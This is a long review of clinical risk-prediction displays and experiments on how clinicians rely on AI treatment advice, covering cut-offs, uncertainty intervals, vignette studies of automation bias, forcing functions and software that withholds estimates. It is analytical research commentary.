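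The case for showing intervals relies more on argument than on tests with clinicians. Riley and colleagues support it with statistical examples and conversations with patient groups, and they call for more research on communication. They do not want every patient to see an interval by default, because it could cause anxiety or confuse someone who already finds a single percentage difficult. Only one of the 130 tools in Gray and colleagues' review came with a test of its own "unsure" output. Its developers checked whether that output reduced missed cases. Until someone measures how doctors prescribe with and without an interval, hospitals should not count on intervals to prevent over-reliance.

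### Cut-offs and colour bands

With a cut-off at 20%, a patient at 19% is labelled "low risk" and one at 21% "high risk", though their estimates differ by only two percentage points. A patient at 60% gets the same label as the one at 21%. If the clinician sees only the label, whoever set the cut-off has already made part of the decision.

Choosing the cut-off for labelling a patient's risk "high" is a value judgment. If treatment helps people who would otherwise have the event and only burdens everyone else, then at a risk of 20% it helps one person for every four it burdens, and it breaks even if the benefit is four times the burden. A developer who sets the cut-off at 20% has assumed that ratio, and at 10% the ratio would be nine to one. A patient who minds the burden more than the developer did should have a higher cut-off, but cannot ask for one if the screen shows only "high".

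Developers often choose cut-offs with little thought for this trade-off. Gray and colleagues found 35 tools whose developers explained how they sorted patients into risk classes. Of these, 17 used arbitrary thresholds, including one that called a risk below 50% low and a risk above 75% high. Another 11 used thresholds that optimised a statistic. A common choice is Youden's index, which is highest at the threshold with the largest sum of sensitivity (the share of cases caught) and specificity (the share of non-cases correctly identified). Giving these two measures equal weight would be hard to defend in a tool that predicts suicide.

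How drugs A and B compare can depend on the cut-off for "high" risk. If the cut-off is 5%, A has a low stroke risk and a high bleeding risk, while B is low on both, so the drugs look equal on stroke and B looks better on bleeding. If the cut-off is lowered to 3.5% and the four estimates stay the same, B's stroke risk becomes high, so each drug has one high and one low risk.

Colour reinforces the risk label, and the clinicians Butler and colleagues interviewed found it useful for telling low, medium, high and critical scores apart. One physician warned, however, that a new colour scheme would clash with the one in the health record, and that nobody would switch between them under stress. Developers also use different schemes. Green means low risk in one tool that Gray and colleagues describe and a smaller prediction error in another. A clinician who uses both tools could see green on a confident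 prediction of high risk and think the risk is low.

An interval matters most when it crosses a cut-off. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* compares two intervals around the 10% threshold for statins. A patient whose risk lies between 30% and 95% should get the same advice across the whole range, but one whose risk lies between 5% and 30% might not. Riley and colleagues describe a case in which the decision depends on how the risk is calculated. A man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation put it at 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap predictions was 4.7%. A display with a 5% cut-off would label his risk "high" by one method and "low" by the other. If it showed the percentage on a scale with the cut-off marked, he and his doctor would at least see how close his risk was to the cut-off.

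### A lymphoma patient on a map

The web tool from Gao and colleagues for maintenance rituximab in follicular lymphoma first records the clinician's own estimate and plan. It then shows the patient's risk of progression within 24 months and a recommendation. Below these, a map shows the patient as a point, with the predicted risk of progression on the vertical axis and the estimated reduction in that risk from the drug on the horizontal axis. Shading divides the map into four areas, for low or high risk combined with low or high benefit. The clinician can also see the patient's risk over time compared with the average, the features behind the predicted benefit, and FLIPI-2, an established prognostic score.

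The two axes are the best part of the design because they separate baseline risk from the effect of treatment. A clinician can see that a high-risk patient may still gain little from the drug. But the recommendation partly undoes that separation, because the tool advises rituximab for everyone except patients with both low risk and low benefit. It therefore advises treating a high-risk patient with little expected benefit, who would face two years of infusions and a higher risk of infection.

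Gao and colleagues call their display a risk–benefit map, but the risk it shows is that of the lymphoma progressing. It leaves out infection and other harms from the drug, which their records did not track systematically. They estimate that 68.0% of patients would receive rituximab if doctors followed the tool, compared with 61.7% under guidelines. They do not list an uncertainty interval among the tool's features. About 30% of patients fell outside the range in which treated and untreated patients were similar enough to compare, and for them a warning or a blank map would be less misleading than a point.

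Gao and colleagues have not tested the model on patients from another hospital. The most reassuring result is that the disease did not progress in any of the eight patients who went without rituximab in line with the tool's advice. With so few patients, the true rate of progression could be as high as 37%. Gao and colleagues report no experiment on whether clinicians read the map correctly or make better choices with it.

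### One hundred people after lung surgery

NSCLC Choice is for patients who have had surgery for non-small cell lung cancer and are deciding on further treatment. *Encounter tool for Shared Decision Making about Adjuvant Treatment of Lung Cancer* (Bandi, Branda and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Mayo Clinic team watched 13 consultations, built a prototype to ease the difficulties they saw, and revised it after trying it in real appointments. The patient and clinician look at it together. A pictograph of 100 people shows roughly how many will and will not die within five years with chemotherapy, chemotherapy plus immunotherapy, a targeted drug, or monitoring alone. The tool leaves out options that do not suit the tumour, and it also covers side effects and the practical demands of each treatment.

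This design shows the outcome, the time horizon and the risk under each option, including no treatment. It leaves the clinician and patient to weigh survival against side effects in conversation. The tool adjusts its figures only for the stage of the cancer, a tumour protein called PD-L1, and mutations in the tumour's EGFR gene. It doesn't adjust for age or other illnesses, so a fit 55-year-old and a frail 80-year-old with the same tumour would see the same 100 people. The clinician has to explain this because the picture doesn't show it.

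Bandi and colleagues have published a plan for a randomised trial but no results. They plan to assign 100 patients at one centre to the tool or to usual care. They will measure how involved patients feel and use recordings to assess how hard clinicians try to involve them. Secondary measures include patients' knowledge and their doubts about the decision. The same clinicians will treat both groups, so habits learned from the tool may carry over into usual care and reduce the difference between the groups. The team will check the recordings for this. Because the trial compares the whole tool with no tool, researchers could not tell from even a clear benefit whether the pictograph worked better than four percentages would have.

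## Experiments with written cases: how advice and explanations change treatment choices

In a vignette experiment, clinicians make decisions about written or filmed cases while researchers vary the advice they see. Researchers can use this method to isolate the effect of one part of a screen. They can also give wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical with real patients, and measure how many clinicians follow it.

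### How researchers score reliance

Suppose a model recommends one of two treatments, and only one is right for the patient. The model is wrong in a share e of cases. Clinicians override a share h of its errors, which corrects them, and a share f of its correct recommendations, which creates new errors. Their review therefore changes accuracy by e·h − (1 − e)·f.

If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and clinicians override half of its errors and 10% of its correct outputs, they correct 5 of every 100 decisions and make 9 wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. For review to improve accuracy, clinicians must override less than about 5.6% of correct outputs (5 divided by 90). If the model is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians still catch half of its errors, that limit drops to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, not results from a study, but they show why researchers need to count both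 kinds of override.

The software may still be worth using if clinicians reach 86% accuracy with it. If they would be right in 79% of cases without it, it raises their accuracy by 7 percentage points, even though they would do better still by following it every time.

Researchers also need to know what clinicians would have done without the advice, because some would have made the same mistake as the model anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians who could see a wrong suggestion gave that diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations. When the researchers hid the wrong suggestion, physicians still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference between the groups was about 16 points and could be due to chance, whereas the first figure alone would suggest that the advice misled physicians in more than half of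 the consultations.

Many treatment choices have no agreed right answer, so researchers usually use expert opinion instead. A panel of experts can reasonably call a drug a poor choice for someone with heart disease, but it could not settle the choice between drugs A and B in the earlier stroke-and-bleeding example, because that depends on the patient's values. Most treatment decisions also have more than two options, so a clinician who rejects a wrong recommendation may pick another wrong treatment.

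### The antidepressant experiment

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran an early experiment on treatment advice (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). They recruited clinicians through social media over two days in August 2019, gave each a $20 gift card, and analysed the answers of 220 who prescribed antidepressants in the United States, 195 of whom worked in psychiatry.

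Each participant chose an antidepressant in 17 cases, which the researchers made from five invented patients by changing names and ages. Every patient had already tried one drug without success, and had one condition that should affect the choice and one that should not. Five cases came without advice. In the other 12, the screen showed a recommended drug and a list of the top five, each with a predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for three months and a risk of dropping out. The researchers invented these figures and made the top recommendation wrong in one case out of three. They labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form a view of one system's accuracy.

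Five academic specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A participant's score was the panel's most common rating for the chosen drug. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

The advice changed participants' decisions. Right recommendations raised their average score by 0.027, which could be chance, and wrong ones lowered it by 0.058, which probably was not. Participants saw twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. If clinicians reacted the same way to a system that was wrong in one case out of ten, their average score would rise by about 0.02. Wrong advice barely affected participants' confidence, which averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with a wrong recommendation.

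Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance. Participants scored 1 whenever they accepted a correct recommendation, so their average of 0.384 means they accepted fewer than four in ten. It is unclear how many of the rejections were errors. The typical participant had ten years' experience of prescribing antidepressants and may have had defensible reasons to disagree with the panel. Some answers may also have been careless, because the survey was short, online and rewarded with a gift card.

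Participants who reported more familiarity with machine learning were more confident but less accurate. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar.

The researchers also varied the explanation beside each recommendation. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature list contained four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. A third kind of explanation consisted of prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

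| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The type of explanation made no measurable difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the feature list, and only that score was significantly below the 0.357 they achieved without advice. They scored 0.036 lower with the feature list than with no explanation, but chance could easily account for that gap, so the experiment does not establish that the list did harm. There was also no sign that the list helped clinicians notice a wrong drug.

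These are early results with simulated advice. Participants had no chance to learn how reliable one system was, as they would after months of use.

### Wrong predictions and clinical training

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American hospital clinicians cases from real patients with acute respiratory failure, along with output from a real model. The model used chest X-rays, test results and vital signs to score the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians then decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. The scores do not estimate what each treatment would do, but each diagnosis has a standard treatment, so a clinician who accepts a wrong score is likely to choose the wrong treatment.

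When the model's prediction was wrong, or in a few cases right but marked as doubtful, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the prediction. Each treatment was a yes-or-no choice, so clinicians who saw the predictions overrode about half of the model's errors, as in the invented example, but they would have avoided more of those errors without the predictions. Unnecessary treatment rose from 40% to 55% of decisions where the patient did not need treatment, and missed treatment rose from 31% to 41% of decisions where the patient needed it.

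Accuracy fell by 18 points among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among the 191 physicians. It fell by 12 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 9 among those who had. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. Clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain their smaller drop.

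A smaller study found a much larger difference by level of training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 15 written breast-imaging cases to 20 doctors training as radiologists. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, and two radiologists edited them and agreed on the right management. Each case included a one-sentence AI estimate of cancer risk that either matched the radiologists' opinion or was deliberately wrong. The trainees then chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and biopsy.

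The junior trainees chose the correct management in 58 of 75 decisions (77.3%) when the estimate was correct and in 34 of 75 (45.3%) when it was wrong. In the cancer cases alone, their correct decisions fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. The senior trainees' results hardly changed, with 68 of 75 decisions correct in one condition and 67 in the other.

The juniors often followed the wrong estimates, although they gave them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. The seniors' rating was 5 for the right estimates and 1 for the wrong ones. Every case included an estimate, so the study cannot show how far the juniors' 45.3% was below what they would have achieved without one. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by a median of 41 percentage points, and senior trainees who reject errors that large might still accept an estimate that is two points out.

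Seniority gave less protection in a mammography experiment on diagnosis by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. Sánchez also describes a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. That result is discouraging for the EU AI Act, which relies on awareness to counter automation bias.

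### Learning from patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians lose trust in bad advice as they see how their patients fare. They ran two online experiments with an invented disease and drug. Physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well or badly in both groups.

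In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others, so they withheld an effective drug from many people because of a false label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other group.

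The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. The correct effectiveness rating was zero for both groups, but physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

By following the labels, physicians lost much of the evidence that could have shown them their mistake. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. Only six or seven went untreated, and four or five of those recovered. Even a physician who noticed the similar recovery rates would have had very few untreated patients for comparison. Developers who train models on health records face the same lack of overlap between treated and untreated patients.

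Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. This lack of information does less to justify their effectiveness ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments had no group with labels from another source, so they do not establish that calling the labels AI-generated made a difference. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that were not described as AI-generated.

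Experience may explain why the physicians differed from the senior radiology trainees. The trainees had learned what a suspicious breast lesion looks like, so they could recognise an absurd estimate, but no physician had experience of the invented disease. Clinicians judging a treatment-specific risk are often closer to the physicians' position. For example, a cardiologist may have treated hundreds of patients with each of two drugs without ever seeing how the same kind of patient fares on both.

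### Sepsis advice that physicians adapted

Wrong advice did not lower the quality of decisions in the largest recent experiment on sepsis treatment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The experiment started from a model that finds the 100 most similar cases in intensive-care records, calculates the share of patients who died under each of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. Doctors' reasons for choosing those treatments could confound the comparison of death rates.

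The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 other patients, using a form of importance sampling. Overall, its recommendations scored better than the doctors' actual decisions. But the advantage disappeared in two groups for whom a doctor might most want advice, patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and patients for whom very different treatments seemed plausible.

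They then recruited 228 American critical care physicians and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician chose among 14 to 16 treatments for each of four to six complex cases, one of them without advice. Five sepsis specialists had rated every treatment beforehand, and the researchers called the highest-rated ones optimal.

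| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice produced a significant change from unaided decisions. Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, but the advantage over options to consider could be due to chance. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendations themselves.

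They achieved this while still taking the advice into account. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the advice was poor, they also seemed to move towards neighbouring treatments, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. The share choosing a neighbouring treatment was 25.5% without advice and 38.8% with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than treatments further from the recommendation.

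The formula for overrides does not account for this behaviour. If a hospital recorded only whether doctors followed the software, it would count a treatment close to the recommended one as a rejection, even though the advice may have helped the doctor choose it.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. The direct evidence is slight, because only seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder, five of them in the single-recommendation group. One "felt like someone else was watching over me".

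The results for the other two formats were more worrying. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of the listed treatments in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without advice, whether the list was good or poor. When the software advised against a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A list may therefore protect independent judgment less than its designers hope. The FDA accepts a ranked list as support for judgment more readily than a single directive, but the list brought no measurable benefit in this experiment.

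The researchers invited almost 1,700 physicians, and those who took part were mostly academics willing to join a study about AI. These participants may be better than the average physician at improving on a poor recommendation. The researchers also chose only complex cases, so the results do not show how physicians would treat routine ones.

### Clinicians, AI and the two together

Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. A physician's opinion column in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, reports figures for what appears to be the same analysis. In its account, the average gain over unaided clinicians was seven percentage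 points, and fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI.

The two findings are compatible. In the invented example, clinicians gain seven points from using the software but still do worse than the software alone. Sánchez reviewed a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which that gap was wider. Physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

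Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern across 420 papers on generative AI in many fields. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, which the second comparison requires. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis excluded experiments with simple predictive models or simulated AI, so it does not cover many of the systems that estimate treatment risk.

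For a hospital whose clinicians will make the final decision, the most important comparison is between clinicians who use the software and clinicians who don't. If those using it do better, patients benefit. Comparing clinicians who use the software with the software alone shows how much accuracy clinicians lose by rejecting good advice, but this requires a reliable standard for the right answer. In the antidepressant experiment, the software "alone" beat the clinicians only because the researchers built most of its recommendations from the expert panel's favourite drugs.

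### Why explanations seldom expose wrong advice

An explanation usually describes what the model used, but the error may come from something the model left out. In the antidepressant experiment, one wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. If a real model did not use the heart disease diagnosis, a list of its most influential features would omit it too. The listed facts could all be true and relevant to depression, and the clinician would still have to remember the heart disease. Such a list also would not reveal confounding by indication, because it describes this patient and not why earlier doctors chose each drug.

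Explanations can also make people more willing to follow advice of any quality. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that used advice drawn from several kinds of data and measured appropriate reliance, or following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

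The formula for overrides shows how both results can occur. Suppose an explanation leaves h at 50% but reduces f from 10% to 6%. With a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, review then lowers accuracy by 0.4 points instead of 4. Decisions improve because clinicians accept more good advice, which a hospital might welcome, but clinicians catch no more of the model's errors, so the hospital could not count the explanation as a safeguard against them.

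The most favourable evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. They treat this result as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. Generative AI can also produce written explanations that contain new information, whereas a feature list mostly repeats the patient's record.

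Explanations seem most promising when they give clinicians new information they can check. For example, a clinician can compare a prescribing rule such as "avoid this drug in heart disease" with the patient's history, and the rule may contradict the recommendation. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who saw prescribing rules beside a wrong recommendation scored higher than those who saw any other explanation, though the differences could be due to chance. The rules came from human specialists, not the model, so they might be more useful as an independent check than as an explanation of the output.

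### What a written case leaves out

Experimenters decide how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in a third of the advised cases in the antidepressant experiment and in half of the radiology cases. Such high rates make the effect of errors easier to measure with a few hundred participants. But as in the mammography experiment, participants who see bad advice every few minutes may become suspicious and so be better prepared for an error than a clinician who has followed good advice for months.

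Written cases also differ from practice in the time available. Physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, with no alarms or other patients to interrupt them. With a real patient, they could repeat an examination, order a test or wait an hour to see whether blood pressure improved. Clinicians in interviews describe doing these things when they disagree with software, but participants who have to pick a treatment from a list cannot.

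Written cases also leave out colleagues. In practice, a junior radiologist who partly distrusts a low cancer estimate could show the images to a consultant, and a pharmacist might question an unsuitable antidepressant. Such conversations could correct many of the errors that these experiments count, but they could also spread an error if the colleague has seen the same estimate. Simulated intensive-care units restore some of this teamwork and time pressure. In most of the written-case experiments, clinicians also saw the advice before recording their own choice, whereas other studies make them decide first.

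Answers in an online survey do not affect real patients, and participants do not have to explain them to a family or a court. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, participants judged a physician after reading a written case about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether the hospital's AI system had recommended a standard or an unusual dose and whether the physician had accepted its advice. If following the system offers some protection from blame, as the title suggests, a doctor in a clinic has a reason to accept doubtful advice that an anonymous participant does not have.

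## Experiments on timing, order and required steps

A hospital that installs a tool for comparing drugs A and B has to decide when clinicians see its output and what they must do to accept or reject it. Clinicians could record a provisional choice before they see the risk estimates. The estimates could appear automatically or only when someone clicks for them, and the order form could be blank or already filled in for A. The hospital could require a written reason for rejecting the advice, or for accepting it. It could also send some orders to a second person for review, and set the software to show no estimate when it lacks the data for a sound one. These choices affect how much effort it takes to disagree with the model, even though the model itself stays the same.

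### Fifty physicians and a patient with chest pain

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 US-licensed physicians commit to an answer before seeing advice from the April 2023 version of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. Each physician watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble, looked at a heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions on triage, risk and treatment. After answering each of the first two questions, they read a response the researchers had prepared with GPT-4. For the last two, on treatment, they typed their own queries. They could then change their answers.

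Physicians who saw a white man as the patient raised their accuracy from 47% to 65%, and those who saw a Black woman raised it from 63% to 80%. Across both groups, the net gain was about 35 correct answers out of 200. The article reports average scores, not how many physicians changed an answer, so some may have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Many of the gains came on the triage question. At first, only 12% of physicians chose the correct answer, which was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Nobody chose anything more urgent than the correct answer, so every physician who improved on this question moved towards more urgent care. Physicians did better on the treatment questions from the start and improved less on them.

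The physicians were more accurate with the Black woman than with the white man, unlike participants in an earlier study that used the same case. The gap was 16 percentage points before the advice and 15 after it. GPT-4's advice therefore did not seem to add bias, but it did not eliminate the gap either. With 25 physicians in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how the two groups used the advice.

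A before-and-after design compares each physician's answers with and without the advice, so differences in skill between physicians cannot explain the change. It also shows who would have made a mistake without the advice. But Goh and colleagues randomised which patient appeared in the video, not whether physicians received the advice. No group reconsidered the case without GPT-4, so the design cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking again. The physicians also knew that the study concerned AI's influence, and a researcher was watching them on a video call. Thinking again probably doesn't explain all of the 18-point gain, but it may explain part of it.

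The study also can't show whether answering first helped, because all the physicians answered first. Nor does it show how well physicians resist wrong advice. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test, which most of the physicians had initially chosen. The physicians would probably have taken that advice as confirmation.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

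*From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), compared the two orders directly. The researchers gave 70 American physicians written diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. Of these physicians, 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own answers, then saw the AI's opinion and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

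| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own first answers | 75% | – |
| AI after the physician's answer | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI from the outset | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The 3-point difference between the workflows could be due to chance. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, physicians who had the AI from the outset scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding first may therefore have led physicians to reject some good advice. Everett and colleagues suggest that an AI opinion is more persuasive before the physician has finished thinking. Persuasion mostly helped in this trial because the AI alone scored higher than unaided physicians, but it could do harm with a worse model.

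The later advice may also have been less useful. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of sampled cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI answered first, its list fully overlapped with physicians' first answers in only 3% of cases. Many physicians therefore got a second opinion close to their own. A conventional risk model that never receives the clinician's choice can't be influenced by it, and a developer using a language model could keep the clinician's answer out of its input.

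Recording physicians' first judgments also makes it possible to count how often their scores rise or fall after they see the AI's opinion. In the study by Everett and colleagues, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They could not make the same count for the AI-first group, because nobody knows what those physicians would have decided alone. A hospital could monitor its software in this way if it collected first judgments.

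The added time is uncertain. The 57-second difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. At 92 seconds per patient, 20 patients would take about half an hour longer. The tasks were long diagnostic puzzles, so the added time would probably be shorter for a choice between two drugs.

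*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists read X-rays with AI support. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's took no longer than those who saw the X-ray and the AI's diagnosis together, but they agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful. Whether patients would benefit from that independence depends on how often the AI is right when it and the radiologist disagree.

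### Steps that force a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical work such as medicine, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

In the experiment closest to clinical treatment, 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants who disliked effortful thinking.

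*To Trust or to Think* (Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people, not specifically clinicians, in which participants over-relied on AI less with forcing steps than with simple explanations. The steps made people decide before seeing the advice, slowed them down, or let them choose whether and when to see it, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more. A hospital that adopted such a step might therefore annoy clinicians and help mainly those already inclined to check.

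*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less work than solving the problem unaided. A forced pause therefore seems more likely to help if the screen directs the clinician to something quick to check, such as the inputs, rather than to the risk estimate itself.

### What ophthalmologists thought

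Bach and colleagues asked ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital, who screen photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, what they thought of such measures. An AI system labels each image green, yellow or red. The doctors spent less time on green images, although they knew the system looks only for diabetic damage and would not flag a tumour or glaucoma. This is anchoring, in which a person adjusts too little from the first answer they see.

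The researchers built a prototype with three measures against it. It hid the AI's result until the doctor had entered an assessment. If the doctor found something abnormal, a box prompted the doctor to justify the finding in writing before the AI's result appeared. If the doctor found nothing abnormal and the AI did, the prototype showed the AI's finding so that the doctor could look again.

Six ophthalmologists went through the prototype. Three expected it to make diagnosis more accurate but slower, and three thought their diagnoses could hardly get more accurate. Two used the colour labels to get through normal images quickly and did not want to lose them. The other four didn't mind losing them, mostly because they already ignored the AI or looked at it last.

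Four of the six doctors thought that the prompt to look again would be the most useful measure. It interrupts doctors only when they have found less than the AI, so it adds no work when the two agree, but it can't reveal an abnormality that both have missed. Some of the doctors felt that the software would be fact-checking them, and one, who thought little of the current system, compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive.

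The written justification was the least popular measure, because it took time and repeated what doctors already put in the patient's record. One doctor rejected it, saying "from an efficiency point of view—no thanks". Another saw value in documenting why she disagreed with a system she trusted. All six thought that the measures could help inexperienced screeners learn. This fits the breast-imaging experiment, in which wrong estimates misled junior trainees far more than senior ones. The interviews covered what doctors at one hospital expected and did not measure accuracy or time.

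### Advice on request, written reasons and second reviewers

When advice appears only on request, clinicians can form a judgment without being anchored by it, but someone who has overlooked a problem has no reason to ask. Automatic advice reaches that clinician but also interrupts everyone else. One of Gajos's designs let people choose whether to see the advice, but it was not tested on prescribing. In the chest-pain study, physicians improved less on the drug questions, where they typed their own queries, but their higher starting scores on those questions could explain the difference. Neither experiment compared automatic drug advice with the same advice on request, so they don't show which leads to better prescribing.

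If clinicians must write a reason only when they override the software, accepting its advice is the quickest way to finish, so those who are running late have a motive to accept doubtful recommendations. Requiring a reason for acceptance as well would remove that motive, but clinicians who agree with the software most of the time would soon start pasting in a stock phrase. The Danish prototype suggests a better arrangement, in which clinicians give the reason for their own judgment before the advice appears. They then have to write about the patient and can't copy the software's reasoning. Bach and colleagues cite research in which justifying a diagnosis improved accuracy, but they did not test whether giving a justification improves decisions made with AI.

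A second reviewer helps most when they judge the case independently. Suppose the software makes 100 wrong recommendations, the clinician catches half, and a pharmacist catches half of the rest. Then 25 errors reach patients. Many more could get through if the pharmacist starts by seeing the same risk estimate and the clinician's signature, so the pharmacist should see the patient's details before the software's output. Few hospitals could provide this kind of review for every prescription. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that hospitals decide in advance which tasks need extra review, based on factors such as the severity of possible harm, whether it is reversible, and how uncertain the output is.

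### When the software gives no estimate

In the experiment on acute respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that withheld some potentially harmful predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had a condition or needed treatment (false negatives). Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A message such as "no estimate: kidney function missing" might prevent this, but it would need testing.

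The researchers chose in advance which predictions to withhold, but software in a clinic has to detect its own doubtful predictions. Language models can be poor at this. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports a test of language models on altered medical questions. Human annotators judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 questions, but the models abstained on only five of those 38.

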